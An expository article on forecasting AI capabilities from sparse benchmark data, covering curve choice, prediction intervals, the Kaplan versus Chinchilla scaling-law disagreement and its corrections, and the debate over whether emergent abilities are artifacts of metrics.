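# Extrapolating AI capability trends from a few noisy evaluations

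## Curves through a few noisy scores

Extrapolating AI capability trends means fitting a curve to AI models' past test results and extending it to predict future ones. The results usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score successive models. Each model is one point on a chart, with its score on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, its size (the number of adjustable parameters) or its training compute (the amount of calculation used to produce it). The capability curve runs through these points, and the forecast is the score it reaches further to the right.

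Forecasters usually have few points to fit. They mostly care about frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, and a benchmark may yield scores for only five to fifteen of them before it becomes too easy. The scores are also noisy, since a model that can solve a fifth of all problems of some kind will rarely solve exactly twenty of the hundred on a test.

People still extend such curves years beyond the data. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% probability. The paper keeps the ten of METR's 32 models that have "gpt" in their names, fits a straight line to the logarithms of their task lengths from February 2019 to November 2025, and extends the line to the end of 2030. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*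 (2025) puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, finds that frontier models gain 0.55 units a year, and forecasts about 4.4 units for October 2028. It calls this forecast naive and reports that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have given a slightly low forecast.

### Four shapes

Most fits use one of four curves.

| Curve | Equation | Becomes a straight line when |
|---|---|---|
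| Straight line | y = a + bx | both axes are ordinary |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(bx) | the vertical axis is logarithmic |
| Power law | y = a·x^b | both axes are logarithmic |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | the vertical axis shows the logit of y/L |

A straight line adds the same number of points every year, and an exponential multiplies the score by the same factor every year. A power law multiplies the score by a fixed factor each time a variable such as training compute grows by a fixed factor, such as ten. It suits compute and model size better than calendar dates, which have no natural zero. The logistic curve, or sigmoid, is almost exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, at time t₀, and then levels off at a ceiling L.

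The scales in the last column follow from taking logarithms. The exponential becomes log y = log a + bx, and the power law becomes log y = log a + b·log x. For the logistic curve, let p = y/L be the share of the ceiling that the score has reached. The odds p/(1 − p) then equal e^(k(t − t₀)), so their logarithm, the logit, is k(t − t₀), a straight line in time. Computing the logit requires a value for L. If the ceiling is unknown, no fixed scale straightens the curve, and software has to fit L, k and t₀ together.

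### Least squares and the prediction interval

The usual way to fit the chosen curve is to plot the points on a scale where the curve is straight, then use least squares. The least-squares line is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals (the vertical gaps between the points and the line). Its slope is Sxy/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of (x − x̄)² over the n points, Sxy is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ), and x̄ and ȳ are the means of x and y. The scale affects the fit because it changes the relative sizes of the residuals. On a logarithmic scale, fitting 6% when the true value is 3% counts as much as fitting 40% when the true value is 20%.

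Suppose the relation really is a straight line plus chance errors of variance σ². A forecast for a new point x₀ then has an error with variance

σ²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

The 1 represents the noise in the future score itself, which more past data cannot remove. The 1/n term represents uncertainty about the average height of the line, and it shrinks as points accumulate. The remaining term represents uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance between x₀ and the middle of the data, so an error in the slope that hardly matters within the observed years can become the largest part of the forecast error a few years later.

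The square root of that expression, multiplied by a factor from the t-distribution, gives the half-width of the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the new score. For a 95% interval, the factor is 3.18 with five points and 1.96 with very many. Dropping the 1 from the bracket gives the confidence interval instead, which is a range for the height of the line and is always narrower. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) keeps the two names separate because a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, while a prediction interval is for a future observation that is itself random.

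All of this holds only if the chosen curve is right. Penn State's statistics course page *Prediction Interval for a New Response* lists the conditions: a linear relation, errors that are independent, normally distributed and equal in variance, and an x₀ within the scope of the model. A forecast for a year beyond the data always breaks the last condition. The formula widens the interval for years farther from the data, but the added width doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't linear.

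### One example

Take an invented test of 100 questions on which the best models score 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20% in years 0 to 4. What will the best model score in year 8? The table gives the answer for three of the curve shapes, with the logistic curve fitted once under a ceiling of 100% and once under a ceiling of 40%. Least squares fits each curve on its own straightening scale, and the misses are in percentage points after converting back. (The power law drops out because year 0 has no logarithm.)

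| Curve | Largest miss, years 0–4 | R² | Forecast for year 8 | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.8 points | 0.944 | 35% | 22–48% |
| Logistic, ceiling 40% | 0.7 points | 0.996 | 37% | 35–38% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 0.1 points | 0.9999 | 67% | 65–68% |
| Exponential | 0.5 points | 0.998 | 137% | 116–162% |

For the straight line, the mean year is 2, the mean score is 9.8%, Sxx is 10 and Sxy is 42, so the slope is 4.2 points a year and the forecast for year 8 is 9.8 + 6 × 4.2 = 35%. The bracket in the variance formula is 1 + 0.2 + 36/10 = 4.8, and three quarters of it comes from the slope term. At year 2, the middle of the data, the bracket is 1.2, so the prediction interval at year 8 is exactly twice as wide as at year 2. The confidence interval for the line at year 8 is 23–47%, nearly as wide as the prediction interval, because this far out the noise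 in a new score adds little compared with the uncertainty in the slope.

The five scores don't rule out any of the four curves in the table. On a test of 100 independent questions, the standard error of a score p, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p(1 − p)/100). That is about 4 points at a score of 20% and 1.7 points at 3%. Each curve misses every score by less than that score's standard error, even the straight line, which fits visibly worse than the others.

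The same comparison shows that the narrow intervals are an accident. The forecaster estimates σ² from the residuals, and these five invented scores lie closer to a logistic curve than real scores from a 100-question test would, so the interval of 65–68% for the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling is far too narrow. If only the last score changes by one standard error, to 16% or 24%, the forecast from that curve becomes 58% or 74%. The exponential forecast becomes 100% or 177%, and the straight-line forecast becomes 29% or 41%. The choice of curve matters even more. The intervals for the straight line, the exponential and the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling share no values, and the whole interval for the exponential lies above the maximum score.

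Prediction intervals are often too narrow even in fields with far longer series. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of forecast error: random noise, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and possible changes in the process itself. Standard intervals for time series generally account only for the noise. For one common family of models, nominal 95% intervals contained the later values only 71 to 87% of the time. Chatfield describes a study by David Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty within the selected model, which is the part that analysts normally report.

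### Why early scores cannot fix a ceiling

In the example, ceilings of 40% and 100% give year-8 forecasts 30 percentage points apart, and the data are not enough to determine which ceiling is right. A ceiling of 25% also keeps every residual within one standard error, and it gives a year-8 forecast just below 25%.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the growth rate of a logistic curve as y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where L is the ceiling. While y is small next to L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is approximately exponential, y′ ≈ ky. The early curve is then roughly L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt), where t₀ is the time of the inflection point. L and t₀ affect this curve only through the product L·e^(−kt₀), so doubling the ceiling and delaying the inflection point by ln 2/k, about 1.3 years at the growth rate of the example, leaves the early curve almost unchanged. Early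 scores therefore determine the growth rate but give almost no information about the ceiling.

If the true curve is logistic, three noise-free scores would in principle be enough to recover it. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that growth need not slow the way a logistic curve does. They construct S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until the score reaches half its ceiling. For such curves, even infinitely many perfect measurements below 20% would not be enough to tell a ceiling of 40% from one of 100%.

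Noise can make a fitted ceiling unreliable even when the logistic form is correct. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, simulated a true logistic curve with ceiling 1 and inflection at time 0, sampled at 16 random times with errors of standard deviation 0.05. The fitting software failed to find an answer with data from times −5 to −2, and also with data running right up to the inflection point. When the data extended to time 2, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. When it extended to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Sampling more points in the same window narrowed the ranges where the software did find an answer, but the fits that had failed still failed.

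Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five points before the inflection and got what looks like a better result. The true ceiling was 1, and their estimates over 500 trials averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But some of the accuracy came from their Bayesian method's starting assumption that all ceilings between 0 and 2 were equally likely, because that range is centered on the true value. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the average suggests.

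Epidemics follow the same curve, and forecasts of them can be checked against real outcomes. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Earlier estimates tend to err in the same direction. According to Sandberg and colleagues, sigmoid fits habitually place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They cite a July 2020 forecast of a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide; by the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times that. The 40% ceiling in the example is exactly twice the latest score, so a fit might produce such a ceiling whether or not progress was about to slow.

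A benchmark is easier to extrapolate than an epidemic or an oil field in one respect, because no score can exceed 100%. That limit rules out the exponential as a forecast for year 8. But the curve may flatten below 100%, just as an epidemic may end before everyone has fallen ill. It is also a mistake to assume that growth will never slow. Cook calls it naive to expect exponential growth forever, even when the data are statistically indistinguishable from it.

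### What a high R² is worth

Charts of capability trends often show an R², the share of the variance in the scores that the fitted curve accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of the scores' squared deviations from their mean. All four curves in the example have an R² above 0.94, three of them above 0.99, but their forecasts range from 35% to 137%.

Any steadily rising series will give a high R² when regressed on any other, including time. The Reed College textbook chapter *Regression with Stationary Time Series* regresses attendance at American League baseball games on real GDP per person and obtains an R² of 0.939 from 47 yearly observations. When the yearly changes in both series replace their levels, R² falls to 0.005. The straight line in the example has an R² of 0.944, but it explains none of the variation in the yearly gains, because it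 implies a gain of 4.2 points every year while the actual gains were 2, 3, 5 and 7.

The straight line's residuals are +1.6, −0.6, −1.8, −1.0 and +1.8, which are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. This pattern suggests that the line is the wrong shape, although with five noisy points it can arise by chance often enough that it is only a suggestion. R² does not reveal such patterns. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, complained that economists kept publishing regressions with impressive R² values even though the errors were plainly correlated from one period to the next.

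### Overfitting, AIC and cross-validation

If fit is a poor guide, one might choose the curve that fits best after allowing for its flexibility. The allowance is necessary because a flexible curve can overfit, following the noise as well as the trend. A fourth-degree polynomial has five adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all five scores, with an R² of 1. It then climbs to 38% in year 7, drops to 15% in year 9 and reaches −22% in year 10. Less extreme cases are common. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline data. Their errors were typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting, and the ratio was higher for the more complicated networks, which had fitted better.

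The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, penalizes flexibility. For least squares, Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, give it as n·log(σ̂²) + 2K, where σ̂² is the mean squared residual and K counts the estimated parameters, including the noise variance. Lower is better. By their rule of thumb, a curve within 2 of the best still has substantial support, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. They insist on a corrected version, AICc, whenever n is less than about 40 times K, as it is by a wide margin for any capability series of five to fifteen points. AICc adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to the AIC.

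AICc cannot compare a straight line with a free-ceiling logistic curve on the example's five scores. The line has K = 3, and the correction alone adds 24 to its AICc. The logistic curve has K = 4, so n − K − 1 is zero and its AICc is undefined. With fifteen scores, both values can be computed, and the free ceiling adds 3.8 to the penalty. The line's AICc would be more than 10 higher only if the logistic curve cut the mean squared residual by 60%, which it can hardly do before the scores have begun to bend.

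Fixing the ceiling in advance avoids the division by zero, but the comparison then depends heavily on the assumed noise. With a 100% ceiling, the logistic curve has as many parameters as the straight line, so their AIC penalties are equal, and the logistic curve's AIC is lower (better) by more than 30. The difference is this large because the five scores happen to lie very close to the logistic curve. If the noise is instead set to the known sampling error of a 100-question test, the difference falls below 2, and both curves keep substantial support.

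Cross-validation is a more direct test, which fits the curve to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. For a forecast, the natural score to leave out is the latest one. Fitted to years 0 to 3 only, the straight line predicts 15.5% for year 4, the logistic curves 18.3% (ceiling 40%) and 20.0% (ceiling 100%), and the exponential 21.2%. The actual score was 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. The straight line misses by slightly more than one standard error, which is weak evidence against it. The other three pass, but their predictions, which nearly agree one year ahead, are a hundred points apart four years ahead.

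More held-out points would help, but the number needed is larger than one might expect. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports experiments, motivated by brain imaging, in which cross-validated accuracy had error bars of around ±10% even with 100 samples, and the usual way of computing those error bars strongly underestimated them. The experiments involved classification, not trend fitting, so the figure does not transfer directly. Still, a series of ten scores leaves very few to hold out, and those few lie closer to the rest of the data than the forecast does.

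Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, reviewed 29 growth curves recommended in the literature and tested them on simulated series. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible curves than the best one, and combined forecasts tended to beat individual curves. In the example, averaging the straight line and the two logistic curves gives about 46% for year 8, a score that none of the three predicts. Reporting only that average omits the more useful fact that curves equally well supported by the data predict scores from 35% to 67%.

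## Power laws for training loss, 2020 to 2025

Benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because there are few scores and the scores have large random errors. Training loss mostly avoids both problems, and it was the first measure of language models that researchers extrapolated far beyond their data with some success.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The reported loss is the average over a long text, measured in nats. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3), or 5%, and a loss of 2 to 14%. Strictly, training loss is the loss on the training text. Some studies use held-out text instead, which makes little difference when a model sees each passage only once.

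Loss is averaged over so many tokens that sampling error almost vanishes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 660 million test tokens and estimated that retraining a model from a different random start changes its loss by only about 0.02. Even a tiny model has a measurable loss, so small models can supply the early points of a curve, whereas they would all score near zero on a hard benchmark. Experimenters can also choose each model's size, data and compute, whereas they can't choose the release dates used to plot trends over time. However, a loss of 2.1 does not show which problems a model can solve, and predicting task scores from loss requires a second fit, which has its own difficulties.

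### The 2020 laws and their advice

Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell as N^(−0.076) with the number of parameters N, as D^(−0.095) with the number of training tokens D, and as C^(−0.050) with training compute C, as long as nothing else limited performance. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5% (2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95).

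Developers had to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a fixed C, increasing N means reducing D. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and MT-NLG (530 billion) were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

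The three power laws predict that loss approaches zero as scale increases. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but knew it had to come eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated that their equations start to contradict each other at about 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but within two years DeepMind had trained Gopher with about two thirds of that compute.

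### Chinchilla's contrary advice

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal model because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text.

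To find the best model size for a compute budget C, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so N^(α+β) is proportional to C^β, and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With the fitted values α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, that exponent is 0.46. Two other methods estimated the exponent without the formula. Reading the lowest loss at each level of compute off the training curves gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitting a parabola to the losses to find each minimum, gave 0.49. All three exponents are far below 0.73, and they imply that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

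For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, the two recommended model sizes were still fairly close, at 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.9 billion under the new one. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model near each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. Gopher's training budget was 576 times larger. Extrapolating to that budget with exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 gives about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters respectively, a sevenfold gap.

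DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and did better on nearly every benchmark. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its data, but a comparison of only two large runs can't determine the exponent precisely. DeepMind also found that straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of its best runs had different slopes. It left this curvature out of its forecast, but noted that the best models for large compute budgets might be even smaller than predicted.

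### Why two careful fits disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and Kaplan's to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Two studies in 2024 found that the schedule explained little of the difference.

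Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to how parameters were counted as a cause of the discrepancy. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token inside the model, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Leaving it out shrinks a small model's size and compute by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this adds equal amounts to the rise and the run of the fitted line of model size against compute, which pushes a slope of 0.5 towards 1.

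To check the size of the effect, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, over the range of model sizes used in 2020, and refitted them without counting embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. Fits to five very small real models gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. The relation without embeddings is not a power law, but it approximates one over a limited range of small models.

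For *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) carried out over 900 training runs, starting from the 2020 procedure and changing one thing at a time. They set out to reproduce Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, rather than the 0.73 that Kaplan obtained after correcting for batch size (the amount of text processed per training step). The table shows their results on one of two datasets; results on the other were similar.

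| Change, added to those above | Exponent for model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2020 procedure) | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.997 |

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed fewer tokens than that, so they had to train past their best stopping point to finish warm-up. This made the best model size at small budgets look too small, and the line from small to large models look too steep. The last row shows runs with the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting adjusted for each model size. These runs reached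 0.50 without learning-rate decay, so decay cannot explain the difference between the two laws.

The two explanations overlap on the counting problem. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the discrepancy to it because they start from the exponent of 0.73, after the batch-size correction. In both accounts the errors are largest for small models and shrink with scale, so they change the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. The misleading fit's R² was 0.999, slightly higher than the corrected fit's. Porian and colleagues also trained one model of 901 million parameters with more compute than any run in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve.

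### The replication of the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla paper also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered it from a figure. They converted each dot's position into model size and compute, and its colour into a loss accurate to about 0.01. They dropped five outliers and refitted the formula to the remaining 240 runs.

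| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |

The refit agrees better with the rest of the Chinchilla paper than the original fit does. Its exponent of 0.51 is close to the 0.50 and 0.49 from the paper's two methods that don't use the loss formula. It also implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published fit implied about 70.

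The published confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, matching the published interval would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, while DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the fault was in the fitting software. An optimizer adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the total misfit, and stops when further steps seem to reduce it too little. DeepMind's team had averaged the misfit over the runs instead of summing it, which made every reduction look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer stopped too early. They had computed the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty.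 Each of those fits also stopped early, near its starting values, so the answers hardly differed and the interval came out too narrow.

The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 10¹¹ tokens. Even the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

### How the floor trades off against the exponent

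A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but adding a floor bends it. If L = E + A·x^(−α), the slope is −α(1 − E/L), which approaches zero as the loss approaches E. This explains another apparent conflict between the two laws. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), while Kaplan's team had reported exponents of 0.050 to 0.057 for the whole loss. At a loss of 3 and a floor of 1.82, the magnitude of the slope is 0.178 × 0.39, or 0.07. Pearce and Song got nearly the same value, 0.069, when they fitted a power law without a floor to their artificial curves. At a loss of 2, the magnitude would be 0.016, so a straight line fitted to small models would predict much too low a loss for large ones.

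Adding E to the formula still leaves uncertainty, because a higher floor with a steeper exponent can give almost the same curve as a lower floor with a shallower one. Two invented curves, 2.00 + 2.00·x^(−0.30) and 1.74 + 2.24·x^(−0.24), show this. They never differ by more than 0.03 as x grows from 1 to 100, which is not much more than the variation between random starts. At x = 10,000 they give 2.13 and 1.99, and their floors are 0.26 apart. The ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate for the same reason. In the Chinchilla data, putting the five outliers back raised E from 1.82 to 1.89, β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500. The standard error of the new B was over 60,000.

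### Judging a fit by its extrapolation

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) found the same trade-off in real data. They trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples and fitted a power law plus a floor to its error rate. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 all gave nearly the same curve once the other parameters were refitted. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best prediction of the error rate between 1 and 2 billion examples.

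One study concludes that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error on larger scales held out of the fit. It fitted formulas to the lower half of each range and checked them on the upper half, across about 90 vision and language tasks. The study's own S-shaped formula, which levels off at chance performance at small scales and at a floor at large scales, generally extrapolated better than the usual power laws. This is a modest test because it extrapolates only to twice the largest fitted scale, whereas Chinchilla's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets behind the parabola method.

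A more recent comparison shows that loss formulas with nearly the same R² can differ widely in extrapolation error. *Skaling* (2026) reports an R² of 0.995 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.998 for its own alternative on one dataset. When extrapolated to larger models, the Chinchilla formula had about three times the error of the alternative, though the two errors were nearly equal in the farthest extrapolations.

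Some loss curves have bends that a floor cannot produce. For these Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ).

The product has one factor for each break. Break i occurs at x = dᵢ and changes the exponent by cᵢ, and a smaller fᵢ makes the break sharper. The paper reports accurate extrapolations for image classification, video generation and several other areas.

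The formula risks overfitting, since each break adds three parameters and enough breaks let it follow any smooth curve. It also cannot predict a break, because data from well before one carry almost no information about it. When x is far below dᵢ, the factor for that break is almost exactly 1, whatever the values of cᵢ and fᵢ. The formula is useful once a curve has begun to turn, but before then a forecaster has to assume that no further break is coming. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects that this formula and the S-shaped one each yield a single curve, even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain.

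### Reporting practice and fitting choices

Other researchers found the faults in the two best-known laws because they could reconstruct the work. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that such reconstruction is often impossible. Of those papers, 45 fitted a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code and 17 provided scores or saved models. Many did not state how many data points they used, and those that did used between 4 and several hundred, mostly under 50. Most did not meaningfully validate their law.

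Li and colleagues then refitted the Chinchilla formula to three datasets (the recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and their own models), varying one choice at a time. Using a single learning rate for all model sizes changed the result greatly, as did removing the largest models. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 at large budgets, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. A study's fit can therefore reproduce the ratio that the researchers expected when they planned the runs.

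The optimizer's starting values also affected the fit. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting from the published parameters led to a fit nearly identical to the published one, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Kaplan's formula for the joint effect of model size and data fared worst. With every variation of the procedure tried, it implied that the optimal amount of training data was a single data point. The survey found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate.

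## Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly, 2022 to 2025

Training loss fell smoothly as models grew, but on some tasks, successive models scored zero or no better than guessing until a larger one did far better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

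One example is a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models. The problems are addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples, and the models got no further training, a set-up called few-shot prompting. Scores were close to zero for GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters and for Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion, and rose at those sizes. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest model in each family did much better.

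These curves have few points. The GPT-3 family had eight sizes, LaMDA 13, and Gopher and Chinchilla only four each. In the Gopher and Chinchilla curves for MMLU, the whole rise lies between the last two points, which are 43 times apart in training compute for Gopher and 66 times for Chinchilla. These curves are consistent with either a jump at one size or a steady climb across the gap. The arithmetic evidence is better, because GPT-3's rise begins between two models only a factor of two apart.

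Flat early results can also make forecasters too pessimistic. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters and eight times GPT-3's training compute, beat chance without such a redesign.

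### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept the published scores but attribute the jumps in them to the metrics researchers used. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for instance as (N/c)^α with α negative. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability of getting a token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. Under the exact match metric, an answer of L tokens earns a point only if every token is right, which has probability p^L if errors on different tokens are independent. A metric that counts wrong tokens instead would average L(1 − p) per answer.

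For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give:

| Chance that a token is right (p) | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The number of wrong tokens halves from each row to the next, but exact match starts near zero and then gains 10, 24 and 25 points. With longer answers, exact match stays flat for longer and then rises more steeply.

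A short test makes the flat stretch look even flatter. At p = 0.6 the true accuracy is 0.6%, so the probability that a model fails all 100 questions on a test is (1 − 0.006)^100, or about 55%. At p = 0.5 the true accuracy is 0.1% and the probability is 91%. Two models can therefore both score zero even if one gets considerably more tokens right. The smallest difference a test can register, its resolution, is one question, or 1% on a 100-question test. A tester would need about 500 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer at p = 0.6.

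The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer's group acknowledge. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely right than p^L implies, and the rise is gentler. The formula also shows why exact match is harder to forecast than loss even when nothing sudden happens, because a 1% relative error in p becomes roughly a 10% relative error in p^10.

MMLU needs a separate argument because its answers are single letters, so L is 1. The usual grade depends only on whether the right option has the highest probability. A model could raise the right option's probability from 10% to 30% and still be marked wrong if a wrong option stayed at 35%. The test is large enough that a real gain of two points would have been visible, since it has 14,042 questions and the standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 points.

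### The tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this account on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. When they generated more test problems, every model, including the smallest, had an accuracy above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts. Four model sizes are too few to establish the exact shape of any curve, but the rescoring is strong evidence that the metric produced the jump, because nothing else changed.

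For BIG-bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results. Using an automatic score for sudden rises, the paper found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Wei had labelled by hand, emergence appeared under 4 metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is limited evidence that the choice of metric produces the jumps, because the share would also be high if BIG-bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks. To avoid this problem, the paper also took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

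The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly in average squared error, but seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff. Transformers that classified handwritten characters one at a time improved gradually, but the improvement looked abrupt when they got credit only for classifying every image in a short sequence correctly.

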